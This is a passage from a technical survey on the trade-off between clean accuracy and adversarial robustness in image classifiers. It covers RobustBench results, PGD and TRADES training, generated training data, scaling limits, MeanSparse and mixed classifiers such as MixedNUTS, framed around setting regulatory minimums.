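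These models don't solve the ℓ∞ problem, because their developers trained them for ℓ2 attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a framework for automated robustness testing, tests ten models from RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks (the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes). It argues that testing in one norm can hide a model's worst failures. If real attackers could make either ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes, a rule would have to set a robustness minimum for each.

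The choice of dataset matters even more than the norm. No robust model on the CIFAR-100 or ImageNet track exceeds 85.21% or 81.48% clean accuracy, respectively, so none could meet any of the three pairs, which all require at least 90%. A more realistic target for CIFAR-100 would be 80% clean and 40% robust accuracy. RobustBench lists one model that meets it, again MixedNUTS, with 83.08% and 41.80%. Wu and colleagues' transformer also meets it, with 82.45% and 44.07% under AutoAttack.

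### Changing the size of the budget

Each leaderboard uses only one budget, so the leaderboards can't show how the loss of accuracy depends on the budget's size. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* compares networks with the same architecture and training schedule that differ only in the budget used for adversarial training. The table gives the results for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with all budgets in the ℓ∞ norm.

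| Budget in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy gap | Robust at 2/255 (%) | Robust at 4/255 (%) | Robust at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.37 | – | 5.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 94.67 | −0.70 | 78.66 | 50.20 | 14.12 |
| 2/255 | 93.22 | −2.15 | 81.91 | 63.93 | 28.29 |
| 4/255 | 90.91 | −4.46 | 81.90 | 68.66 | 39.79 |
| 8/255 | 86.40 | −8.97 | 78.13 | 68.15 | 45.09 |

Each doubling of the training budget at least roughly doubles the loss of clean accuracy. Three of these networks reach both 90% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy against a budget of 2/255, two do at 4/255, and none does at 8/255. Minimums of 93% and 70% can be met at 2/255 but not at 4/255. Robust accuracy was measured with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, and AutoAttack would probably give somewhat lower values.

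Training against a stronger attacker than the rule requires can make a model fail. At a test budget of 4/255, the network trained at 8/255 is robust enough but fails because its clean accuracy is only 86.40%, while the one trained at 4/255 passes. The robustness ranking also depends on the test budget. The network trained at 2/255 is the most robust of the five at 2/255, but at 8/255 it is much less robust than the one trained at 8/255. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also found that the ranking of two models could reverse when the budget changed.

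The drop in clean accuracy at a given budget differs between tasks. Training the same type of network at 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 18.1 points on CIFAR-100, 10.0 on Tiny-ImageNet and 9.0 on CIFAR-10.

The experiment was mainly meant to test a network that receives the expected attack budget as an extra input and adjusts to it. On CIFAR-10, this network has 94.56% clean accuracy and 46.63% robust accuracy at 8/255, a better combination than any single row of the table. But the two figures appear to come from different settings, one for no attack and one for a strong attack. A real system has to classify a picture without information about whether someone has altered it. Under the model clause, the maker would have to choose one setting and use it for both tests.

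### A limit on the accuracy gap

A rule could cap the accuracy gap at 5 points instead of setting a minimum clean accuracy, while still requiring 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The number of leaderboard models that pass would then depend on the reference accuracy used to measure the gap.

| Reference standard model | Its clean accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy needed (%) | Models that pass |
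|---|---|---|---|
| Best published | 99.50 | 94.50 | 2 |
| Median published | 98.90 | 93.90 | 2 |
| WideResNet-28-10, as listed by Bunzel | 96.00 | 91.00 | 17 |
| WideResNet-28-10, as tested by RobustBench | 94.78 | 89.78 | 18 |

The most robust model on the leaderboard has 93.68% clean accuracy. It fails the first two versions of the rule and passes the other two. Only two models pass all four versions, and both are hybrids.

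Naming an architecture doesn't fully determine the reference accuracy either. The last two rows are for the same type of network, yet they differ by 1.22 points, and *Towards One-for-All Robustness* gives a third value, 95.37%. For ResNet-18, Bunzel uses 93.02%, while the standard version in *Towards One-for-All Robustness* reached 95.09%. The differences presumably come from how each group trained its network. With a 5-point limit, a two-point uncertainty in the reference can easily change whether a model passes.

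One solution would be to train a standard model with the same network, data and schedule as the robust one. But if the maker did this, it could make the accuracy gap look smaller by training the standard model badly, so the tester would have to do the training or at least check it.

Using the best published model as the reference avoids that problem but makes the rule stricter over time. The best standard accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.62% in 2018 to 91.00% in 2022, so the gap for an unchanged robust model with 78% clean accuracy would have grown from 2.6 points to 13. Fixed minimums don't have these problems, although someone still has to decide how high to set them. A gap limit is more useful as supporting evidence, for instance when a provider claims under the EU AI Act that it lost no more accuracy than necessary.

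### How far the figures apply

Extra training data complicates the comparison between robust and standard models. The leading CIFAR-10 model used 300 million additional synthetic images, which RobustBench doesn't count as extra data. A standard model might also have become more accurate with them. If so, Bunzel's figures understate how much accuracy the defence itself sacrifices. But the figures might also overstate the loss, because researchers competing on the leaderboard want high robust accuracy above all, and might have kept more clean accuracy if the ranking had rewarded it.

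The budget may also be a poor model of real attacks. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes pictures so strongly that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that the changes become easier to detect as resolution increases. This supports a smaller budget, which would also make higher minimums attainable. But the result doesn't show that a detector is enough, because the paper also reports attacks that were about as successful and much harder to detect.

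Robustness to attacks also doesn't guarantee robustness to accidents, and the AI Act covers the latter in a separate paragraph. In an example from Croce and colleagues, the standard model correctly labelled 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models correctly labelled 22.0% to 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case, because adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption. But a maker of outdoor cameras could meet the minimums for both accuracy and adversarial robustness and end up with a system that works worse in bad weather.

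Robust models also don't necessarily categorize pictures as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* describes an experiment in which participants chose between two categories for each of a set of artificial pictures, designed to make two robust ImageNet classifiers disagree. Seventeen other models from RobustBench agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were deliberately difficult, so agreement on ordinary photographs should be higher.

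A standard-setter would need the same measurements on the kind of data a real product uses. In face recognition, for example, high clean accuracy doesn't imply robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports tests on FaceScrub, a set of face photographs. An undefended network identified 95.8% of faces correctly, but none of 1,024 test pictures under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Four versions with defences meant to protect the privacy of the training data had clean accuracies between 91.1% and 95.0%, and their robust accuracy was also zero. The defences lowered clean accuracy by up to 4.7 points without adding any robustness to these attacks, so a regulator can't treat a loss of accuracy as a sign that a system is robust.

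## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10

An influential adversarially trained classifier from 2017 correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, and 45.8% under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. By 2024, the most robust classifier on the leaderboard, also adversarially trained, reached 93.7% on unaltered images and 73.7% under a stronger attack. Between 2017 and 2024, researchers changed the training objective, the supply of training images and the network size, and these changes affected the two accuracies differently.

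### Training against projected gradient descent

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct category a high probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead tried to lower the loss after the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

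Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, and 𝔼 for the average over pictures x with labels y. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is training against it. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so they approximated it with projected gradient descent:

1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to the picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising each colour value would raise or lower the loss.
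3. Move every colour value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting picture.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big),$$

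where α is the step size and Π moves the picture back within the limits. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven rounds with steps of 2 and a budget of 8, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a colour value of 100 starts at 103 and the loss rises as the value increases. It moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the method cuts back to 108.

According to Danskin's theorem, lowering the loss on one perturbed picture also lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the perturbation is the worst one. Neither condition holds exactly here, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily during training. The attack was also hard to improve on. When the team restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. A rare and much worse perturbation could still exist.

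The wide network had 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. After adversarial training, its accuracy under attack was 56.1% against the single-step method from the panda example, 50.0% against the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% against a 20-step attack. Whether it met a 50% robustness minimum would therefore have depended on the number of steps in the test.

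Training against the single-step attack gave no robustness to projected gradient descent at this budget, because the network learned to handle only the narrow set of perturbations that the single-step attack produces. Network size also mattered. On handwritten digits, very small networks were accurate after ordinary training but gave every image the same label when trained against projected gradient descent.

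### TRADES and its weight β

The original objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues added one in TRADES, a training method based on their split of the robust error into ordinary error and boundary error. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The second, weighted by β, is large when a permitted perturbation can greatly change the network's probabilities. The second term doesn't involve the correct label, so a network that gave every picture the same probabilities would reduce it to zero. The first term is needed to penalize such a network for its wrong answers.

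TRADES adds a little random noise to the image before the first step of the inner attack. Without the noise, projected gradient descent would stay at the original image, because the second term of the loss is at its minimum there and has zero gradient.

The bound behind the method is easiest to follow with two classes, where the network outputs a score f(x) and the sign of the score is the label. Take the hinge loss, φ(z) = max(1 − z, 0), which is at least 1 whenever z is zero or negative. If a permitted x′ flips the label, f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, so φ(β f(x) f(x′)) is at least 1. Averaging the largest such value over all inputs therefore gives at least the boundary error. A known result covers the ordinary error: it exceeds the lowest possible error by no more than the hinge loss exceeds its own lowest possible value. Adding the two gives

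$$R_{\text{rob}}-R^*_{\text{nat}}\ \le\ \big(R_\phi-R^*_\phi\big)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(\beta f(x)f(x')\big)\Big],$$

where R_rob is the robust error, R*_nat the lowest ordinary error any classifier could have, R_φ the average hinge loss and R*_φ the lowest possible hinge loss.

The inequality holds for every positive β, so developers can't use it to choose a value. It also doesn't certify any particular network. The version for ten categories uses a different loss and puts β in front of the second term. Training only approximates the maximum.

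Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, with ten values of β. The table gives results for eight of them, with robust accuracy measured against a 20-step projected gradient descent attack with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Measured robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
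| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

As β rises, each further point of robust accuracy means losing more clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by about 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.3. The last step, from 4 to 5, adds 0.4 points of robust accuracy and loses 1.2 points of clean accuracy. On handwritten digits, an easier task, raising β over the same range lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

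Of the values tried, only β = 2 would meet a rule requiring 85% clean and 48% robust accuracy in this test. No value comes near the 60% robust accuracy in the model clause. A larger network does better. With β = 6, a WideResNet-34-10 had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. It gained 9.6 points of robust accuracy and lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy, a favorable trade-off. Several later changes raised both clean and robust accuracy.

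### Excess margin

An image's margin is its distance from the nearest point where the classifier's label changes. Robustness only requires a margin larger than the perturbation budget. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli found in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* that adversarial training increases the margin too much in some directions, which hurts clean accuracy.

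Suppose a picture of a cat lies 3/255 from the boundary with dogs, and the perturbation budget is 8/255. The boundary has to move by a little over 5/255 to make the classifier robust on this picture. If training moves it by 12/255, the extra movement may cause the classifier to label some dogs as cats without making it more robust at the required budget.

Helper-based adversarial training adds images that are perturbed beyond the budget and deliberately mislabeled. This discourages the network from moving the decision boundary too far. The method reportedly produces a notable improvement in clean accuracy with no loss of robustness.

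*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) links the problem to the size of the perturbation budget, ε. As ε grows, more training images get an excessive margin, and perturbed copies of images near the boundary end up among unperturbed images of another class. This may partly explain why clean accuracy fell faster at larger training budgets in the experiment described in the previous section.

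### Generated training pictures

Adversarially trained networks do much better on their training images than on new ones, so more training images should help. TRADES can use unlabelled images because the second term of its loss needs no label. For robust self-training, Raghunathan and colleagues replace the missing label with a standard model's prediction in both terms of the loss.

Suitable pictures aren't always available, even without labels. Researchers therefore began to make them with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues replaced an older diffusion model with a newer one and left most of the training unchanged. They trained the newer model only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. It produces a picture for a requested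 category, which serves as the picture's label.

For the smallest set, they generated five million images, scored them with a standard classifier and kept the best fifth in each class. Each training batch was 30% original images and 70% generated ones. With larger sets, they kept every generated image and lowered the original share to 20%. The table shows results under AutoAttack for one architecture, WideResNet-70-16.

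| Generated pictures | Diffusion model | Clean accuracy (%) | Measured robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 1 million | Older | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| 100 million | Older | 88.74 | 66.11 |
| 1 million | Newer | 91.98 | 65.54 |
| 5 million | Newer | 92.58 | 67.92 |
| 50 million | Newer | 93.25 | 70.69 |

Several groups trained these networks for different lengths of time, so not every difference in accuracy comes from the images. The fairest comparison is between the rows with 100 million images from the older generator and 50 million from the newer one, because both networks trained for 2,000 epochs with the same batch size. With half as many images, the network using the newer generator had 4.5 points higher clean accuracy and 4.6 points higher robust accuracy. These gains are unlikely to be due to chance, since five runs of a smaller network varied by only about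 0.15 points. People can't tell the two generators' images apart by eye.

Pictures derived from the original 50,000 can help partly because they prevent robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new pictures falls late in training while the training loss keeps improving.

How much generated pictures help depends on the generator's training data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a network trained without generated pictures had 51.56% clean and 21.56% robust accuracy. Adding a million pictures from a generator trained only on Tiny-ImageNet raised these to 53.62% and 23.40%. With a generator trained on the full ImageNet collection, they rose to 65.19% and 31.30%. Someone building a classifier from a small, specialised dataset, such as pictures of a rare skin disease, would probably see a gain closer to the smaller one.

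### Larger networks and a possible ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more pictures and larger networks could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, using generators of different quality. They then fitted the loss with a formula of this form:

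$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E.$$

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. B and E also depend on the quality of the pictures. After fitting the formula to some generators, Bartoldson and colleagues could predict the loss for other generators fairly accurately.

The formula gives the best balance between N and D for a given amount of compute. With ten times as much compute, the network and the number of training images should each be about three times as large. By this standard, the WideResNet-70-16 in the table above was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same compute, had 93.11% clean accuracy (0.14 points lower) and 71.59% robust accuracy (0.90 points higher). With more compute, a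 WideResNet-94-16 reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. This is a bold extrapolation, because their best network used only a little over 10²¹ operations. The formula describes only WideResNets, and the vision transformer from the previous section, which has higher clean and robust accuracy than their best network, suggests that a different design can shift the curve.

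A comparison with people gave a similar ceiling. AutoAttack fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three people labelled the attacked versions of these pictures and then the originals, and were about 25 points less accurate on the attacked versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%.

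Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the attacked pictures as invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled category. For 39% of these, most participants chose the same wrong category as the network. These pictures contradict the assumption behind the 8/255 budget that no permitted change alters the correct label.

Since a single harmful perturbation counts as an error, a classifier that labeled these pictures as people do would fail on at least the 727, so its robust accuracy could not exceed 92.7%. Meeting a 95% requirement at this budget would mean giving some pictures labels that people reject. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. This evidence is thin because all three people belonged to the research team, and CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that people sometimes misread the originals too. Results might differ for larger pictures.

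### MeanSparse

The highest AutoAttack figure on the leaderboard came from a change made after training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took finished networks and added an operation before each activation function, the step that transforms a layer's values before they pass on. For each channel, a group of related values, they calculated the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over the training set. The operation then replaces every value close to the mean with the mean itself:

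$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu&\text{if }|a_{\text{in}}-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\a_{\text{in}}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The idea is that small variations around the mean contain little information about the category, but an attacker can exploit them. On the WideResNet-94-16, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.68% to 93.63%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. According to Bunzel, the resulting model was still 5.9 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best standard model. The constant α has to stay small. On another network, α = 0.25 raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points, but α = 0.5 lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

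The operation also hinders gradient-based attacks in a less useful way. Small changes to a value within the flattened range don't affect the output, so the gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and tested whether it explained the gain. Under an attack that uses random search instead of gradients, the operation improved a ResNet-18's robust accuracy by about 3 points. Under another attack, which they designed to try to avoid the flattened ranges, the ResNet-18 had 53.56% robust accuracy, compared with 51.56% before the operation was added.

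They ran that second attack only on this small network. As the previous section describes, stronger attacks later pushed the large network's robust accuracy slightly below the 73.71% it had without MeanSparse. The gain on the large network was therefore probably an artefact of the test, but a certificate based on AutoAttack alone would have recorded 75.28%.

### Two methods from 2026

*Robust Alignment*, from April 2026, also examines pictures near the decision boundary. Some earlier methods gave these pictures more weight in training, while others, including helper-based training, reduced their influence. Wang, Ye and colleagues selected the training pictures that the network labels correctly but that a perturbation smaller than 0.8/255 can make it mislabel, and varied how strongly they perturbed them during training. This barely changed robust accuracy, but a suitable strength improved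 clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbation of all the other pictures sharply reduced robustness.

Their method therefore uses a smaller, fixed perturbation for the pictures near the boundary. It also makes two variants of a picture, for example by cropping it differently, attacks both, and blends the attacked versions. An added loss term pushes the network's output for the blend to match the same blend of its outputs for the two variants before the attack. This is meant to make the network's internal representation change gradually as the perturbation grows, as long as the label stays the same. In tests on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, the method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than four standard methods and 14 more recent ones.

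Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use the diffusion model itself as well as the pictures it generates. To remove noise from a picture, a diffusion model has to represent what the picture shows. They train the classifier so that its representation of an attacked picture resembles the diffusion model's representation of a slightly noisy version of the same picture. They report higher accuracy on both clean and attacked pictures for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The finished classifier runs without the diffusion model, so it is no slower to use.

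A simple classifier built directly on the representations resisted small perturbations better than a standard model did, but it needed adversarial training to compete at the usual perturbation budget.

### Training towards a joint requirement

None of these methods takes the two minimums as an input. A developer using TRADES trains a network with one β, measures both accuracies and tries again with another β if either is too low. Constrained learning puts the limit into the training problem. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) apply it to adversarial training in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*. One version is

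$$\min_\theta L_{\text{rob}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)\le c,$$

where L_rob is the average loss under attack, L_clean the average loss on unaltered pictures, and c the limit. Training alternates between two updates. The first adjusts the weights to lower L_rob + μL_clean, where the multiplier μ is the current weight on the clean loss. The second changes the multiplier:

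$$\mu\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\ \mu+\eta\,(L_{\text{clean}}-c)\big\}.$$

The constant η sets how fast μ changes. While the clean loss is above the limit, μ rises and training gives more weight to unaltered pictures. Once the loss is below the limit, μ falls, leaving the network room to become more robust. The method searches for the right weight during a single training run. To require both accuracy and robustness, a developer can set a limit on each loss and give each its own multiplier.

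The procedure finds the most robust network within the limit when the losses are convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false low points. Neural network losses are not convex, so the guarantee for them is only approximate. It requires a rich enough family of networks, enough data, and training that nearly minimises the weighted sum for each multiplier, which nobody can confirm for a large network.

Even a perfect solution would limit the loss, whereas a rule would limit the share of errors. A low enough loss also limits errors, however. A network that picks the wrong category has given the correct one a probability of at most one half, so the usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is at least 0.69. An average clean loss below 0.069 therefore ensures at least 90% clean accuracy on the same pictures, and an average loss under attack below 0.277 ensures at least 60% accuracy under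 that attack. Many networks with higher losses would also reach these accuracies, so limits this strict could rule out good solutions. In practice a developer would start with looser limits and tighten them if the measured accuracy fell short.

The limit also applies only to the pictures and perturbations used in training. Amini and colleagues used one strong attack to test the WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million generated pictures. Under attack, it labelled 94.7% of the original training pictures correctly, but only 73.5% of the test pictures. A developer can reduce this problem by using pictures kept out of training to update the multiplier, but a tester still has to measure the finished network on new pictures.

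If no network can meet both limits, the multipliers keep rising. This is a useful warning that the limits may be impossible to meet together, though poor training can also cause it.

### The cost of training

Adversarial training calculates the gradient once for every round of the attack, in addition to the one calculation in an ordinary training step. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this typically makes training more than ten times slower, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate nine times slower with a ten-round attack. This is manageable for a small network. Amini and colleagues trained each ResNet-18 in about six hours on one GPU. Adding MeanSparse to a much larger network took under two minutes, plus the time to search for a good α.

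The best results took far more computation. Training Llama-7B, a language model from 2023, took about 4 × 10²² operations by the rule of thumb that Bartoldson and colleagues use. Training their best classifier, which sorts tiny pictures into ten categories, took at least a fortieth of that, not counting the computation used to generate the training pictures.

A large laboratory can therefore be able to meet minimums for both accuracy and robustness that a small firm can't. A standard-setter could ask how much the cheapest passing model cost to train, which isn't listed on the leaderboard. The cost of using the model also matters, and a developer can reduce it by choosing a smaller network. A network half the recommended size needs only about 10% more computing in training to reach the same predicted loss.

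### Categories that lose more than the average

Both minimums in the model clause apply to average accuracy over all test pictures. With ten equally common categories, a classifier could mislabel every cat and still reach 90% clean accuracy. It could also have zero robust accuracy on four categories and still reach 60% robust accuracy overall.

Adversarial training affects the CIFAR-10 categories unevenly. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 93% clean and 67% robust accuracy on automobiles, but 65% clean and 17% robust accuracy on cats. Cats resemble dogs and several other categories, so their pictures probably lie closer to a decision boundary.

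In a product, the weak category might be pedestrians or melanomas. A rule can prevent this by setting minimum accuracy and robustness for each important category, much as FIDO sets a limit for each attack type. Constrained training can follow this rule by giving each category its own limit and multiplier. Testing is harder, however, because CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test pictures per category. At an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 points for one category, compared with 0.5 for the whole set.

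## Mixing an accurate classifier with a robust one

If an adversarially trained network misses one of two minimums, the developer has to train again. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, propose a cheaper method. They take a finished standard model and a finished robust model, run both on every picture, and average their output probabilities:

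$$p_i(x)=(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x)+\alpha\,h_i(x).$$

Here g_i is the probability the standard model gives to category i, h_i is the robust model's probability for the same category, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The mixture outputs the category with the highest weighted average.

### An example with three categories

Suppose α is 0.6. The table gives invented probabilities for three pictures, in the order cat, dog, bird.

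| Picture | Standard model | Robust model | Mixture | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, attacked | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.51, 0.46, 0.03 | cat |
| Dog, unaltered | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.64, 0.06 | dog |
| Another cat, attacked | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.58, 0.06 | dog |

The attack on the first cat completely fools the standard model, but the robust model is confident enough to keep the mixture correct. On the unaltered dog, the robust model is wrong with low confidence, so the standard model's correct prediction prevails. The mixture misclassifies the second cat, although the robust model alone would have been right.

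### When the mixture inherits robustness

Call the correct category y. The worst an attack can do to the standard model is make it give y a probability of 0 and some other category i a probability of 1. Let m be the robust model's smallest margin, meaning the lowest value that h_y − h_i takes for any other category and any perturbation within the budget. Then

$$p_y-p_i=(1-\alpha)(g_y-g_i)+\alpha(h_y-h_i)\ \ge\ -(1-\alpha)+\alpha m.$$

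If m ≥ (1 − α)/α, the right-hand side is at least zero and the mixture keeps the correct label, apart from a possible tie at equality. A margin can't exceed 1, so this condition requires α to be at least one half. With α at 0.6, the robust model needs a margin of 0.67, which it has on the first cat (0.75) but not on the second (0.30). With α at 0.9, it needs only 0.11, which it has on both.

The result holds for any standard model, even one that is wrong on every attacked picture. It also explains why Bai and colleagues average probabilities instead of the raw scores used to compute them. An attacked standard model can add at most 1 − α to a wrong category's probability, but a raw score has no upper limit.

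If a proof guarantees the robust model's margin, the mixture is certified too. Without one, developers estimate the margins by attacking the network.

### Confidence when right and when wrong

A lower α lets the standard model correct more of the robust model's errors on unaltered images, but it also lets an attacker overturn more of the robust model's correct answers. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if the robust model has larger margins when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on unaltered images.

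In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) measured the lead of the top category over the runner-up for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The median lead was 0.933 when the classifier was right under attack and 0.378 when it was wrong on unaltered pictures. The limit of 0.67 from the example lies between the two. A standard ResNet-18 showed the opposite pattern, with an average lead of 0.982 when right on unaltered pictures and 0.998 when wrong under a 20-step attack.

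With these two networks, accuracy under attack rose from near zero to over 30% as α passed 0.5, while clean accuracy fell only slowly above that point. Bai and colleagues also mixed a standard network with one trained by TRADES at β = 6. The mixture could reach about 92.5% clean accuracy and 50% accuracy under a 20-step attack, a better combination than TRADES gave at intermediate values of β.

### Adaptive smoothing

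The best α depends on the picture, because a perturbation aimed at the standard model has little effect on the robust one, and vice versa. Adaptive smoothing therefore adds a third network that sets α for each input instead of using a fixed value.

Bai and colleagues prove that if pictures with different labels lie far enough apart, α can be set for each picture so that the mixture is right whenever either classifier is. But the function that sets α in their proof uses the correct label, so it can't be used on a new picture, whose label is unknown.

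The third network is adapted from one designed to detect attacked pictures. It reads intermediate values from both models and is trained on unaltered and attacked pictures while those models stay fixed. Some of the training attacks are also designed to lower α, since an attacker would want to shift weight to the standard model. For CIFAR-10, the system keeps α between 0.96 and 1. Even an attacker who fully controls the third network can't change the label as long as the robust model's margin stays above 0.042.

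The mixture's robustness depends heavily on the attacks used in training. On CIFAR-100, one version trained on 20-step attacks that had no access to the third network's gradient. It kept 40.0% accuracy under those attacks but only 23.5% under AutoAttack. Training on two of AutoAttack's four attacks raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 32.9%, still below the 37.0% of the robust component alone, and lowered clean accuracy from 84.0% to 80.9%.

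### MixedNUTS

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, drop the third network and increase the difference in confidence directly. They first standardise the robust model's raw scores for each picture to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each standardised score z then becomes

$$s\cdot|u|^{p}\cdot\mathrm{sign}(u),\qquad u=\mathrm{GELU}(z+c),$$

where GELU is a smooth function that pushes negative values towards zero and barely changes large positive ones. The constants s, p and c are the same for every picture. With p = 4, the value used for CIFAR-10, a u of 2 becomes 16 and a u of 0.5 becomes about 0.06, before multiplication by s. If one category stands out, it therefore stands out more. If several categories have middling scores, their probabilities end up nearly equal. The order of the categories hardly changes, so the robust model's own clean accuracy stays within 0.02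 points.

The standard model's output becomes a probability of 1 for its chosen label and 0 for the rest. This does little harm under attack, where the model's confidence is already close to 1, and raises its confidence on unaltered pictures. The mixture then uses the robust model's label if the robust model gives it a probability more than (1 − α)/α above that of the standard model's label, and uses the standard model's label otherwise.

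For CIFAR-10 the tuned α is 0.999, but the standard model still affects many predictions. The reshaping makes many of the robust model's leads tiny, and the standard model determines the prediction when the lead is below 0.001. Requiring a minimum α would therefore do little to limit the standard model's influence.

### Results on three datasets

The table lists clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, both in percent. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at the perturbation budgets that the RobustBench leaderboards use. For MixedNUTS, the attack is adapted to the mixture.

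| Dataset | Standard component | Robust component | Adaptive smoothing | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50 / 0.00 | 93.27 / 71.07 | 95.23 / 68.06 | 95.19 / 69.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38 / 0.00 | 75.22 / 42.67 | 85.21 / 38.72 | 83.08 / 41.80 |
| ImageNet | 86.18 / 0.00 | 78.92 / 59.56 | – | 81.48 / 58.50 |

For CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing used a slightly different robust component, with 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy.

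MixedNUTS helps most on CIFAR-100, where it gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.87 points of robust accuracy. This closes about half of the gap in clean accuracy between the two components, compared with a little over a third on the other two datasets. Adaptive smoothing gains 9.99 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 but loses 3.95 points of robust accuracy, so the better choice depends on whether the minimum for clean or robust accuracy is harder to meet.

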